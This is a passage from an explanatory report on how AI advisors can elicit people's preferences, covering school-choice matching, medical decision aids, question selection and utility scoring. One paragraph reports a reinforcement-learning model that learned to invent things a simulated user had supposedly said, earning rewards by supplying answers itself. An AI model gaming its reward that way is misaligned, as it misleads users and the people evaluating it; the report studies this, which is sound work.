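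The two rules differed more in the consequences of misreporting than in how often people misreported. Under deferred acceptance, misreporting never helped and usually left the person's place unchanged. Under the adjusted rule, it changed the result more often and harmed significantly more of the people who did it. So even if the adjusted rule did lead more people to rank truthfully, an office would have to weigh that against the greater harm to those who still misreported.

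### Chatbots that explain and agents that rank

A chatbot could answer each applicant's questions about the rule, which an email can't do. AEA RCT Registry's *Do Generative AI Chatbots Increase Dominant-Strategy Play in Matching Mechanisms?* (2026) describes a trial designed by Kitadai and Nishino at the University of Tokyo to test whether this helps. Two hundred participants were to rank four schools once, half of them with a chatbot. In most such experiments, people may rank truthfully out of habit, without understanding the incentives. To distinguish habit from understanding, half the participants in this trial would face a reversed form of deferred acceptance, in which the best strategy is to submit one's true order upside down, so ranking truthfully out of habit would be a mistake.

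If the chatbot raised the share of correct lists under both rules, that would be good evidence that it improves understanding. If it helped only under the ordinary rule, it might just be encouraging people to be truthful. The registry entry, from January 2026, gives no results. With about 50 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to about 77%, but could easily miss a smaller one. The chatbot can also only explain the instructions, and mustn't recommend a ranking or reveal general properties of the rule. The step-by-step description did little for Gonczarowski and colleagues' participants, so a disappointing result wouldn't show that a chatbot free to explain why ranking truthfully is safe would fail too.

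Some applicants will want an AI agent to submit the list for them. Hoshino and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash true preferences and let them choose what to submit, in markets with five applicants and five places. In two of the markets that Cerrone and colleagues had used with people, the agents were truthful 95% of the time under deferred acceptance and 87% under the adjusted rule. People were truthful roughly 55% and 70% of the time. Unlike people, the agents were more truthful under deferred acceptance, the rule that is actually strategy-proof. They sometimes named the rule and its best strategy without any prompting, so their training data probably included descriptions of it.

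The agents were unreliable strategists, though. They misreported often under immediate acceptance and usually gained from it, but their misreports under the adjusted rule often got them a worse place. They were also a little less truthful when the same problem was about jobs instead of schools, although the incentives were the same. An applicant who has an agent write their list should therefore still check it against their own preferences.

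Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested ways to reduce such errors in four older and weaker models. Under deferred acceptance, these models misordered 4.2% of school pairs on average. The rate fell to 0.2% when the instructions explained that "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate", and to 1.7% when they instead laid out what happens after each acceptance or rejection. But prompts to plan through the rounds or to think about what others believe made the models' choices worse overall. More capable models were already close to truthful, so they had little room to improve.

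Zhu and colleagues also replaced the full ranking with a series of yes-or-no questions about whether a particular school was the student's favourite among those left. Two models made no errors, one made three in 210 answers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku made 16 in 194. These figures count wrong answers rather than misordered pairs, so they don't show whether the questions worked better than a full ranking.

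Zhu and colleagues also analysed the models' stated plans in auctions and found that better bids didn't come with better explanations. A short explanation of why truthful bidding is safe made bids considerably more accurate, but the idea appeared in none of the 600 plans written after it. Another prompt led to far more discussion of worst cases in the plans but didn't improve the bids. A developer should therefore judge an agent by the lists it submits rather than by how well it explains them.

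### What Mira's advisor should say and check

Once the advisor has confirmed that the truth is safe under the office's rules, it might tell Mira:

> The other applicants' lists and the schools' priorities determine which schools have a place for you. Your own list can't change that. The office will give you whichever of those schools you ranked highest. So it makes sense to put North first, even if you think it will probably turn you down. If it does, your chance at Middle will be just as good as if you had never listed North.

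The first three sentences follow the menu description, the fourth is a plain recommendation, and the last addresses one of the reasons that applicants in Israel gave most often. Gonczarowski and colleagues deliberately left out a recommendation because they were studying understanding, but Mira's advisor has no reason to do so. If Mira wants to know how the rounds work, the advisor can show her afterwards, since most people can learn them but may not conclude that truthful ranking is best.

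Asking "Does that make sense?" would tell the advisor very little, and so would a quiz on the rounds, judging by the parents who passed one and misreported anyway. It is better to ask about consequences, with a mixture of right answers so that she can't pass by always saying no:

- If you submit Middle, North, South and get Middle, might you have got North by ranking it first? (Yes.)
- If you submit Middle, North, South and get South, might another order have got you Middle? (No.)
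- To get the best place you can, might you ever need to put your favourite second? (No.)

Someone who guesses has a one-in-eight chance of getting all three questions right, so the advisor can add one or two more if she hesitates. If she gets one wrong, it can show her the relevant row of the table and try a new example. Most people won't put up with the 18 questions that Gonczarowski and colleagues used.

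Finally, the advisor should compare the list she plans to submit with the preferences she gave earlier. If North has slipped to second place or disappeared, the advisor should ask her why, since the Israeli pop-up suggests a warning alone won't be enough. She may have visited North and changed her mind, in which case the advisor should update her stated preferences. She may still think a rejection would count against her, which the advisor can correct. Or she may say she couldn't bear to hope for North and not get it. The advisor can then tell her that leaving it out means giving up a 30% chance of getting into her favourite school, ask whether she would feel the same in September, and submit the list she chooses.

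## Asking questions without supplying the answers

Mira's advisor can check her list only against the preferences she gave it earlier, and those may depend on how it asked. Much of the evidence on this comes from medicine. Omar, a fictional patient with a worn knee, can have the joint replaced or try a year of exercise therapy. Surgery is more likely to end the pain, but it means weeks of recovery and a small risk of serious complications. The better choice depends on how much Omar minds the pain, the recovery and the risk.

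### Five ways to ask

| Method | A question for Omar | What it measures | Burden | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open description | "What do you hope will be different a year from now?" | What matters to him, in his own words | One question, but hard to answer well | Leaves out whatever doesn't come to mind |
| Ranking | "Put these in order: less pain, a short recovery, a low risk of complications." | Order, but not the size of the gaps | Light for a few items, heavy for a dozen | Favours items near the top of the list |
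| Paired comparison | "Would you rather have mild pain after a long recovery, or moderate pain and no recovery?" | Which of two packages he prefers | Each is easy, but he may need many | Gives too much weight to the most important feature |
| Swing weighting | "If you could improve only the pain or only the recovery time, which would you improve? How much is the other worth by comparison?" | How much each improvement matters | Demanding, and needs explaining | Ignores how large the improvement is |
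| Gamble between health states | "What chance of a good result would make you give up moderate pain for certain?" | The value of a state of health, mixed with his attitude to risk | The hardest, and sometimes upsetting | Makes the certain state look too good |

An open description can bring up things the advisor would never have asked about, but people don't always describe their preferences accurately. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, asked people to write down which email addresses a website should accept. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". People also found answering yes-or-no questions or judging examples less demanding than writing a description.

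The number of paired comparisons grows quickly, from three pairs for three items to 66 for twelve. Economists often ask people to choose between whole packages instead, in what they call choice experiments. The OECD describes these as a way to value several features of an environmental resource and the trade-offs between them. But these choices can be biased in the same way as in Slovic's road-safety example, where people gave too little weight to cost.

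Swing weighting deals with trade-offs directly. Omar imagines a treatment that is as bad as possible in every respect and says which feature he would improve first. That improvement scores 100, and he rates the others against it. He might give 60 to cutting the recovery from twelve weeks to none. If the treatments' recovery times differed by only two weeks, his rating should be much lower, but people often give about the same rating because they are rating recovery in general.

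An advisor can use a gamble to measure how much someone values a state of health. Suppose Omar is indifferent between moderate pain for certain and an operation with a 70% chance of a good result and a 30% chance of a bad one. On a scale where the bad result is 0 and the good one is 100, moderate pain is then worth 70 to him. Someone who hates taking risks would demand better odds before choosing the operation, and so would give moderate pain a higher number even if it bothered them just as much as it bothers Omar.

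### Picking the next question

Omar won't answer 50 questions, so the advisor should choose the ones it will learn most from. Suppose it thinks he is equally likely to be a patient who mainly wants the pain to end or one who mainly wants to avoid an operation. Its uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. If the chance of one type is *p*, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

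Suppose patients of each type give their type's usual answer to a question 80% of the time. After hearing Omar's answer, the advisor will be 80% sure of his type, which leaves *H*(0.8) = 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the question yields 0.28 bits. A question with 95% accuracy leaves 0.29 bits and yields 0.71. Four of the 80% questions, with independent errors, would together yield only 0.69 bits.

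*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to make this kind of calculation. The model lists possible users, proposes questions, and predicts how each user would answer. The expected information gain from a question is the uncertainty about its answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the preferences the system is trying to learn were already known. The subtraction matters because an answer can be hard to predict and still be useless. Someone's favourite ice cream may be hard to predict, for example, but asking about it wouldn't help the system learn their taste in films.

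In a guessing game, this method found the right answer 37 percentage points more often, on average, than simply telling the model to ask good questions. It did much worse when the model picked the most informative question by its own judgement instead of by calculation. Choudhury and colleagues also had to discard guesses that contradicted earlier answers, because models often failed to take those answers into account. The method brought a smaller improvement in film recommendations, where it had to learn the tastes of 200 simulated users.

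Patients may also decline to answer. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) adjusts the information gain for the chance of a response. If only 30% of patients would answer the 95%-accurate question, it yields 0.21 bits on average. The weaker question yields 0.25 bits if 90% would answer it, so the advisor should ask that one. If Omar's heart condition rules out surgery, neither question is worth asking, because his answer can't change the recommendation.

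### Why the most informative question can be a leading one

Choosing questions by information gain rules out some leading questions. Applicants mostly agreed with the earlier leading question about Middle, whichever school they preferred. If the advisor's model accounts for this, the leading question yields only 0.14 bits, compared with 0.53 bits for the neutral one.

But the calculation works only if the question doesn't affect the preference it is meant to reveal. Suppose Omar hasn't made up his mind, and the advisor asks, "Are you someone who gets problems fixed, or someone who puts up with them?" He says he gets problems fixed, and then chooses surgery to be consistent. If 95% of patients go on to choose in line with their answer, the question appears to yield 0.71 bits of information. A neutral question about pain and recovery might predict only 80% of choices, because it leaves people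 freer to change their minds. A system that learned to ask the questions that best predict people's final choices would therefore ask the loaded one.

This kind of influence can push people in opposite directions without changing the overall share who choose surgery, so the developer could detect it only by comparing people with similar basic values, as described earlier. It is simpler to let the advisor choose only from questions that people with no stake in the outcome have checked for loaded wording.

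Li and colleagues looked for signs that questions from a language model had changed people's preferences, and found none. They compared the overall share of "yes" answers among people the model had questioned with the share among people who had only written a description. They would therefore have missed shifts in opposite directions that cancelled out. With only 20 to 30 people for each method and topic, they could also have missed a modest shift in one direction.

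### Defaults, order and framing

A form supplies an answer more bluntly when a box is already ticked. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) recruited 132 patients with incurable chest diseases for *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*. Each patient received a real advance directive, which records the care someone wants if they become unable to decide. One version had comfort-oriented care already ticked, another had life-extending care ticked, and a third had neither. Among patients who completed the form, 77% chose comfort when it was the default, 61% when there was no default, and 43% when life extension was the default. In the same order, 54%, 45% and 26% refused a feeding tube.

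The researchers then phoned the patients, explained how the forms differed and read their choices back to them. Only two of the 95 wanted to reconsider, and neither changed a choice about care. This supports the earlier warning that people may approve of a choice afterward even if an advisor steered them to it.

The effect also appeared in larger and different groups. In *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), a trial with 515 seriously ill patients, the shares choosing comfort were 63.5%, 49.5% and 37.5% among those who returned a valid form. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports that 32.6% of Chinese cancer patients chose comfort when it was the default, compared with 16.3% when the form had no default. In the 515-patient trial, however, the forms made no detectable difference to time out of hospital, quality of life or place of death,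 perhaps partly because barely half of the patients returned a valid form.

The order of the options probably affected Halpern and colleagues' results. They put the ticked option first, and they put comfort first on the form with no default. Since people tend to choose whatever comes first, the gap between the form with comfort ticked and the form with no default may understate the effect of the tick. A chatbot has to describe one treatment before another, but it can at least randomize the order.

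The wording of the facts matters too. In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better long-term survival, but some patients died during it or soon afterwards. Radiation was chosen by 18% of people when the figures gave the chances of surviving, and by 44% when the same results were stated as chances of dying. The change in wording affected doctors as much as patients.

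Urging people to think harder doesn't seem to be enough. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* describes a trial in which researchers encouraged some seriously ill hospital patients to deliberate and made others answer intuitively. The two groups' choices about life support didn't differ. Perhaps the patients' first answers already reflected their values, or perhaps they had little to deliberate about without new information.

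Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, say that measuring a constructed preference is more like architecture than archaeology, because the questioner helps to build it rather than dig it up. They propose a "building code" of guidelines to prevent faults in the construction, and argue that the rules should depend on the purpose. Someone who wants to predict what patients will choose from a badly designed form should probably reproduce the form's faults, but an advisor should remove them, since its aim is to help Omar form a preference that fits his values.

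*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* tries to put the code into practice by first teaching people the method and having them practise on a familiar decision. It had only two participants, both managers of oyster habitats. After the training, their answers didn't seem to give too much weight to the most important feature.

### What decision aids achieve

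Patient decision aids are the best-tested way of helping people with such choices. These pamphlets, videos or websites set out the options with their benefits and harms, and help people work out what matters most to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants, covering 71 decisions. Compared with usual care, the aids raised knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100. People who used them were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, and less likely to leave the decision to the clinician.

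They were also 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that fitted their informed values. If 40 in 100 patients would do so under usual care, 70 in 100 would with an aid. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a plain-language summary of the review, expresses only moderate confidence in this result because only 21 of the trials measured it. Aids also have less to add where most people already choose well. *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* found one study of fit, in which 94.2% of women with an aid and 92.7% of those without one chose in line with their values.

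The aids made no difference to regret. This is reassuring about harm, but we would also expect it if people mostly come to accept whatever they chose. When patients used the aids during a consultation, it took only about a minute and a half longer.

The main limitation of these trials for an advisor is that usual care could mean general information or nothing at all, so they show that information combined with help in clarifying values works, but not how much of the benefit comes from the questions. The review also covers evidence only up to March 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

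### Whether language models ask

Most work on language models as questioners starts from Li and colleagues' experiment with 388 people. GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, when stealing bread is acceptable, or which email addresses are valid. It then predicted their judgements on new cases. On all three topics, it predicted better after asking yes-or-no questions than after reading people's own written descriptions, although the difference on the question about stealing bread could have been due to chance.

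Those models had instructions to ask questions. Without such instructions, models often don't ask enough. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents on phone tasks with missing details, some of which are in the user's history and the rest known only to the user. The best agent asked for just 44.3% of what only the user knew, and between 23% and 40% of the agents' questions were unnecessary. With a separate clarification stage, the agents asked for more of the missing details and completed more tasks, but they also asked more unnecessary questions.

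Asking more questions wouldn't help with things the user hasn't yet formed a view about. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, divide a product's features into three kinds: those people can simply state a preference about, such as price, those they need to see examples of, and those they can't judge without an explanation. When 25 people shopped for an imaginary sweater, every one needed an example or an explanation for at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. But Saracay and colleagues counted any stated preference as a success, so the examples may simply have given people something to say.

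They then tested five models with simulated shoppers who needed the same kinds of help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when given the shopper's full preferences at the start. After a conversation, shoppers picked the right item from its recommendations only 27.6% of the time. The models asked many questions, but none explained anything without being asked, and a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions were to confirm things shoppers had already said. When the researchers replaced one model's descriptions of the items with complete ones, shoppers' accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. Newer models may do better, but Omar needs explanations as well as questions, because he can't say how he feels about a possible second operation if nobody has told him that artificial knees wear out.

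Developers can also train models to ask better questions. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, start with a complete profile of someone's taste in films. They delete its details in stages, most specific first, and generate a question that would recover what was deleted at each stage. A model then learns to ask those questions in reverse order, starting with genres and working toward directors and special effects. Training raised the overlap between the profiles it reconstructed and the true ones from 0.40 to 0.68 on a scale up to 1. Starting with general questions also helps an advisor avoid steering people, since a specific question suggests an answer. If Omar first hears "Are you worried about infection?", he may well start to worry about it.

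In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) instead use a small statistical model that learns which preferences tend to go together. It asks five questions, each depending on the answers so far, and infers the person's other preferences. The final responses matched simulated users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a much larger language model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for good results). These preferences were about how to present an answer, such as how much detail to give. Inferring unstated preferences is riskier for a treatment choice. If most patients who want to be active also want surgery, the system may assume the same of Omar. It should mark such guesses and ask him about any that affect its recommendation.

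Bose and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation in which 29% of attempts to find out users' preferences made the response fit them worse than a generic one would have. When they gave the reinforcement-learning model a more talkative simulated user, it learned to invent things the user had said earlier. The simulated user went along with these inventions, so the model earned rewards for supplying the answers itself.

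Most of these newer results come from simulated users whose true preferences the researchers fixed in advance. Even the simulated shoppers in Saracay and colleagues' study, who discover their preferences during the conversation, always discover the same ones. A leading question can't change what such users want, so a model can do very well on these tests and still steer real people.

### An interview with Omar

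Suppose Omar's surgeon expects that, a year after the operation, 85 in 100 patients like him would have little pain and 15 would still have a lot. Exercise therapy would probably leave him with moderate pain. Nobody has tested the following sequence as a whole, but there is a reason for each step and its place in the order.

1. The advisor tells Omar what the options are, including doing nothing for now, when he has to decide, and who can read his answers. He may hold things back if he thinks his insurer will see them, so he needs to know this before he says anything.

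2. It asks, "What would you like to be able to do in a year's time that you can't do now?" It hasn't yet described the treatments in detail, so it has given him little to echo. Omar wants to walk in the hills again. He also mentions that his wife is ill and relies on him, which a standard list of considerations might well have missed.

3. It describes the treatments in random order, recommends neither, and gives the results both ways: 85 in 100 have little pain, and 15 in 100 still have a lot. This doesn't remove framing effects entirely, but at least neither version stands alone.

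4. It asks, "If 100 people like you had the operation, how many would still have a lot of pain a year later?" If Omar says none, the advisor explains again, because any preference he stated now would rest on a mistake.

5. It asks what he finds hard to picture. He has no idea what the first weeks at home would be like, so the advisor shows him accounts from patients who were glad they had the operation and from others who regretted it. It also explains that the new joint may eventually need replacing, which he wouldn't have known to ask about.

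6. Now that he knows what he is comparing, it asks him to weigh the improvements. He gives 100 to reducing his pain from severe to mild, and 60 to avoiding twelve weeks of needing help at home. The advisor then asks about six weeks instead of twelve. If he still says 60, he may not be paying attention to the number of weeks, and the advisor should point this out.

7. It asks what chance of a good result would make him choose surgery over moderate pain for certain. This is the hardest question, so it comes late, and the advisor approaches it from both ends. Starting at 50% and going up, Omar accepts at 70%. Starting at 100% and coming down, he refuses anything below 90%. The surgeon's 85% lies in between, so his answers point to different treatments. The advisor shouldn't just take the average. It asks what he was thinking about each time, and he says that on the way down he had started to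 wonder how his wife would cope if it went wrong.

8. It reads back what it has understood: "You would accept the operation to get rid of the pain, but not if it left your wife without help. What have I got wrong or left out?" A patient can answer "Is that right?" with a polite yes, whereas this question invites a correction. The advisor asks it before recommending anything, so that Omar doesn't adjust his wishes to fit the recommendation.

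9. It stops when no likely answer would change its advice. For Omar, one question still could, and it isn't about his preferences. The advisor asks whether anyone else could look after his wife while he recovers.

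## Turning answers into a ranking of options

An advisor has to combine a person's answers into a recommendation. Nadia, a fictional accountant, has job offers from a bank, a hospital and a start-up, and she cares about pay, hours and how interesting the work is. Decision analysts call these features attributes. In the standard method, the advisor scores each offer on each attribute, weights each score by how much the attribute matters to Nadia, and adds up the weighted scores to get the offer's utility.

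### Three job offers

Nadia scores pay, hours and interest from 0 for the worst she would consider to 100 for the best. Pay of £30,000 a year scores 0 and £50,000 scores 100, while a 60-hour week scores 0 and a 40-hour week scores 100. She rates interest by feel. When the advisor uses swing weighting, she gives 100 points to raising pay from worst to best, 60 to the same change in hours and 40 to the same change in interest. Dividing each number by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for pay, 0.3 for hours and 0.2 for interest.

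| Offer | Pay (score) | Hours a week (score) | Interest score | Utility | Utility if she gives hours 70 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | £48,000 on average (90) | 54 (30) | 40 | 62.0 | 60.5 |
| Hospital | £40,000 (50) | 44 (80) | 55 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| Start-up | £38,000 (40) | 52 (40) | 100 | 52.0 | 51.4 |

The bank's utility, for example, is 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 62.

The bank's pay is uncertain. The salary is £42,000, which scores 60, and Nadia has a 75% chance of an £8,000 bonus, which would raise the score to 100, so the average score is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 = 90. If the chance of a bonus were only 50%, the pay score would fall to 80 and the bank's utility to 57, below the hospital's. The advisor should therefore check the bonus as carefully as it checks her weights. Taking the average assumes that she doesn't mind the risk. If she has a large mortgage, a year on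 £42,000 might be much worse for her than its score suggests, and the advisor could measure that with a gamble like the one it put to Omar.

Adding up the scores assumes that how much one attribute matters doesn't depend on the others. But Nadia may tolerate long hours only if the work is interesting, in which case 54 dull hours at the bank are worse for her than the sum suggests. An advisor can ask about such combinations, but not about all of them when there are many attributes.

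### When a small change reverses the ranking

Nadia gave hours 60 points, but she might as easily have said 70, and then the hospital would come first. If *t* is the number of points she gives to hours, the bank's lead over the hospital has the same sign as

100 × (90 − 50) + *t* × (30 − 80) + 40 × (40 − 55) = 3,400 − 50*t*,

so the ranking reverses when *t* passes 68. Few people could say whether they mean 60 or 68.

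The advisor should tell her this, and it can put the question in terms she can judge. The bank would pay £8,000 a year more on average for ten more hours a week. By her own weights, the hospital's more interesting work is worth £1,200 a year to her. So she should choose the bank only if she would work the ten extra hours for £6,800 a year, and she may know at once whether she would.

The start-up's place in the ranking is much more stable. It would come first only if she gave interest about 76 points instead of 40. The advisor can mention this briefly and use its remaining questions to ask about the hours.

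The advisor can decide how far to vary a weight by looking at how much the person's own answers vary, as Omar's did when the advisor approached the gamble from both ends. If Nadia's answers about hours range from 50 to 80 points, the bank is anywhere from 4.7 points ahead to 2.7 behind, and the advisor should call it a tie rather than hide that in a numbered list with the bank at the top.

A tie also means she can't lose much on these three attributes by choosing either job. If hours should really get 70 points, the bank's offer scores half a point lower than the other job. She can reasonably decide based on something the scores leave out, such as how much she liked her future manager.

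### Errors in people's own scores

Some business schools already ask people for numbers like Nadia's. Wharton assigns course schedules with Course Match, which has students value each course from 0 to 100 and add or subtract points for pairs of courses that go especially well or badly together. Before Wharton adopted it, Budish and Kessler (2022) tested it in an experiment on students' real preferences, reported in *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) summarises the errors students made. They gave values to only about half of the 25 courses. They could have adjusted 300 pairs, but the average student adjusted 1.08 and the median student none.

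The preferences students did report were often inaccurate. When students compared the schedule they had received with others, about 16% of their answers contradicted the numbers they had reported. The median gap between the two schedules in those cases was 13%, so many weren't close calls. Even so, 42% preferred their Course Match schedule to one from the school's previous bidding system, while 32% preferred the old system's. Budish and Kessler judged the reports accurate enough for students to benefit.

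Soumalias and colleagues propose correcting the errors by asking students which of two schedules they prefer. A machine-learning model starts from the values a student reports for each course and adjusts them after each answer. In their example, four courses are really worth 85, 70, 50 and 40 to a student, who reports 75, 77, 42 and 45. The student can take any two except the first two together. Based on the reported values, the best pair is the second and fourth courses, which are really worth 110 together. The true best pair is the first and third, worth 135. After two comparisons, the model's estimates are 80, 72, 47 and 40, which are still wrong but put every schedule the student could have in the right order, with the first and third courses at the top.

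They then simulated 100 students whose errors resembled those in the experiment. With Course Match alone, the average student got 79.3% of the utility that the system could have provided if it had known everyone's full preferences. Without reporting errors the figure was 98.8%, so the form's own limits caused little of the loss. Ten comparisons per student raised the average to 87.6%, and raised the worst-off student from 41.5% to 52.2%. The choice of comparisons mattered, since ten random ones added only 0.6 points to the average. A student who was the only one to use the feature ended up better off in 78.5% of cases and worse off in 10.4%.

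The simulated students answered every comparison correctly in the main runs. Soumalias and colleagues report that the gains stayed high when many answers were wrong, but real people's errors may not be random. Slovic's road-safety example also suggests that a choice isn't always a better guide to what someone wants than a rating. If Nadia's comparisons contradict her weights, the advisor should show her the contradiction and let her decide which to change.

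### From a description to utilities

Scoring every option also takes more patience than most people have. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) had a language model score the options from a short description. They recruited 781 people on Prolific, a website where people do surveys and other small tasks for pay. Each participant wrote a paragraph telling a friend which tasks to pick for them and which to avoid, with a bonus for describing their tastes accurately. Participants then ranked 50 tasks that paid $10 to $20 an hour and took 5 to 45 minutes, and chose one to apply for, knowing that others might apply for it too.

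Most of the rankings were incomplete. The items started in random order, and sorting 50 randomly ordered items takes at least 39 moves on average, but participants' final lists were only about 19 moves from the starting order. People typically moved their favourites to the top and left much of the rest alone. MBA teams who ranked 31 companies for a semester-long project, where the stakes were higher, also left their lists partly unsorted, though less so. An advisor that treated such a list as a full ranking would mistake some of the random starting order for preferences.

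The descriptions included things that a ranking doesn't show. One participant had no microphone or webcam, and another avoided tasks about animals because an earlier one had contained upsetting material. Such statements also apply to tasks the person has never seen, which is useful in a job search, where new offers keep arriving.

To produce utilities, Rusak and colleagues gave each person's top-ranked task a value of 1. The model picked the task that fitted the description worst, which got 0. To value each of the other tasks, the model answered, on the person's behalf, the kind of gamble used in Omar's interview, with the best and worst tasks as the possible outcomes. The resulting ranking matched people's own rankings much better than chance, and the match was closest for those who had put the most effort into sorting.

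The researchers then put each participant into two simulated markets of 50 people, one with those whose rankings were most like theirs and one with those whose rankings were least like theirs. They allocated the tasks in each market by three methods:

- In random serial dictatorship, people take turns in a random order, and each gets the highest remaining task on their own ranking.
- In the single-application game, people get the one task they applied for, unless several applied for it. A lottery then picks one of them, and the others get nothing.
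- In the Hylland-Zeckhauser method, everyone has a similar budget of artificial money with which to buy chances of getting each task, and popular tasks cost more. This method needs to know how strongly people want each task, so it used the model's utilities.

Two days later, 704 of the participants returned. Each saw the tasks that the three methods had assigned them in one of the two markets and chose one without knowing which method had produced it. In the market with little competition, about 45% chose the task from the single-application game, about 35% chose the one from random serial dictatorship, and the fewest chose the one from the model-based match. In the market with heavy competition, the single-application game's share fell to around 30% and the model-based match gained substantially, but random serial dictatorship, which used people's own incomplete rankings, was the most popular.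 The abstract's claim that participants preferred the model-based matches to simpler alternatives under heavy competition is therefore overstated.

It makes sense that the model helped more when competition was heavy. When tastes differed, most people could get a favourite, and they had already put their favourites at the top. In those markets, 63% of participants had their first choice among the tasks they were shown, so the model could improve little and risked adding mistakes. With heavy competition, only 26% did. More people ended up with tasks from further down their lists, where their own order was partly random and the model's estimates were more useful. The utilities also show who would lose most by missing a popular task, which matters only when people compete for it.

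The experiment can't show which of these explanations is right, because the model-based match used both different data and a different allocation method. Running random serial dictatorship on the model's rankings would have helped separate the effects of the data and the method. Some participants also had only two tasks to choose from, sometimes because they had lost the lottery for their single application. This is more likely under heavy competition and would by itself raise the other two methods' shares. In simulations, the Hylland-Zeckhauser method produced much higher welfare when competition was heavy, but Rusak and colleagues measured welfare with the same utilities the method had used.

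An advisor could keep the person's own order for the few options they have clearly thought about and use a model's estimates to rank the rest. It should show which part of the ranking is estimated, so that the person can correct it before a rejection leaves them relying on it.

### Whether stated values change the advice

A model may also repeat a person's values without giving them much weight. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) gave four language models two short cases, one of a cancer patient on chemotherapy and one of a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. The models recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5. Each model saw each case once with no stated preference and 12 times with different preferences, such as valuing quality of life over length of life, for a total of 104 trials.

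Basu uses four measures to compare those answers. A model's default leaning is its average rating when the patient states no preference. The value sensitivity index is how far the rating moves after the patient states a preference, divided by 4, the largest possible change. If a rating falls from 3 to 2, the index is 0.25. Eight of the preferences should make treatment more or less aggressive, and directional concordance is the share of those eight after which the rating moved in the direction Basu had predicted. The acknowledgment rate is how often the model reported taking the patient's values into account.

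| Model | Default leaning (1–5) | Mean sensitivity index | Moved in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 8 of 8 |

All four models acknowledged the patient's values in every trial, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.13 to 0.27 of the possible range, or roughly half a point to one point. So when a model acknowledges a preference, that is not evidence that the preference affected its advice.

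It is harder to say how large the changes should have been. If a case has only one sensible treatment, a model should recommend it whatever the patient prefers. The index also depends on where a model starts. Gemini started at 2, so it had only one point of room to move down. It moved up two points for patients who wanted to live as long as possible but didn't move for those who put quality of life first. Some of Basu's predictions are also debatable, such as that patients who don't mind the cost should get more aggressive treatment. The study used two cases, ran each trial once and relied on ratings that the models gave themselves, so it is better at showing how to measure the problem than at ranking models. Newer models may behave differently.

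Basu then tried six remedies on GPT-5.2, using only the chest-discomfort case. Without them, the model's index was 0.167, and it moved in the predicted direction for four of the eight preferences. Asking it to list the patient's values before recommending anything lowered the index slightly, to 0.146. Worked examples raised the index to 0.229 but didn't increase the number of preferences for which the model moved as predicted. Asking what it would recommend to someone with the opposite values didn't increase that number either. Two other remedies, having the model score each treatment against several criteria and having it report its own default leaning, each raised the index to 0.229 and the number of preferences from four to five. The sixth remedy used a second prompt to get an ethics auditor's review of the recommendation, but Basu never passed the review back to the model, so it couldn't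 have changed anything. None of the six results was statistically significant.

Giving a model exact weights might seem better than describing values in words. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on diagnosis tasks. Decisions reveal weights if one also knows the decision maker's beliefs. Suppose missing an illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1. If *p* is the chance that the patient is ill, diagnosing illness has an expected loss of 1 − *p* and diagnosing health has an expected loss of 10*p*, so diagnosing illness is better when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. Someone who waits until *p* reaches 50% to diagnose illness is treating the two errors as equally bad.

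Yamin and colleagues asked four models for probabilities, decisions and the weights behind those decisions. The decisions matched the stated weights in only 24% to 58% of cases. When the researchers specified the weights, the models usually moved toward them, but some stopped short, some went too far and a minority moved the wrong way. Telling a model the correct probability also changed the weights its decisions implied.

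A developer can avoid much of this by having the language model collect Nadia's answers and ordinary software add them up. The model can still misjudge how interesting the hospital job is, but it can't quietly change the weight given to interest. If a model has to write the recommendation itself, the developer can change one stated preference at a time and check whether the recommended option changes when it should.

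### Patients who can't speak for themselves

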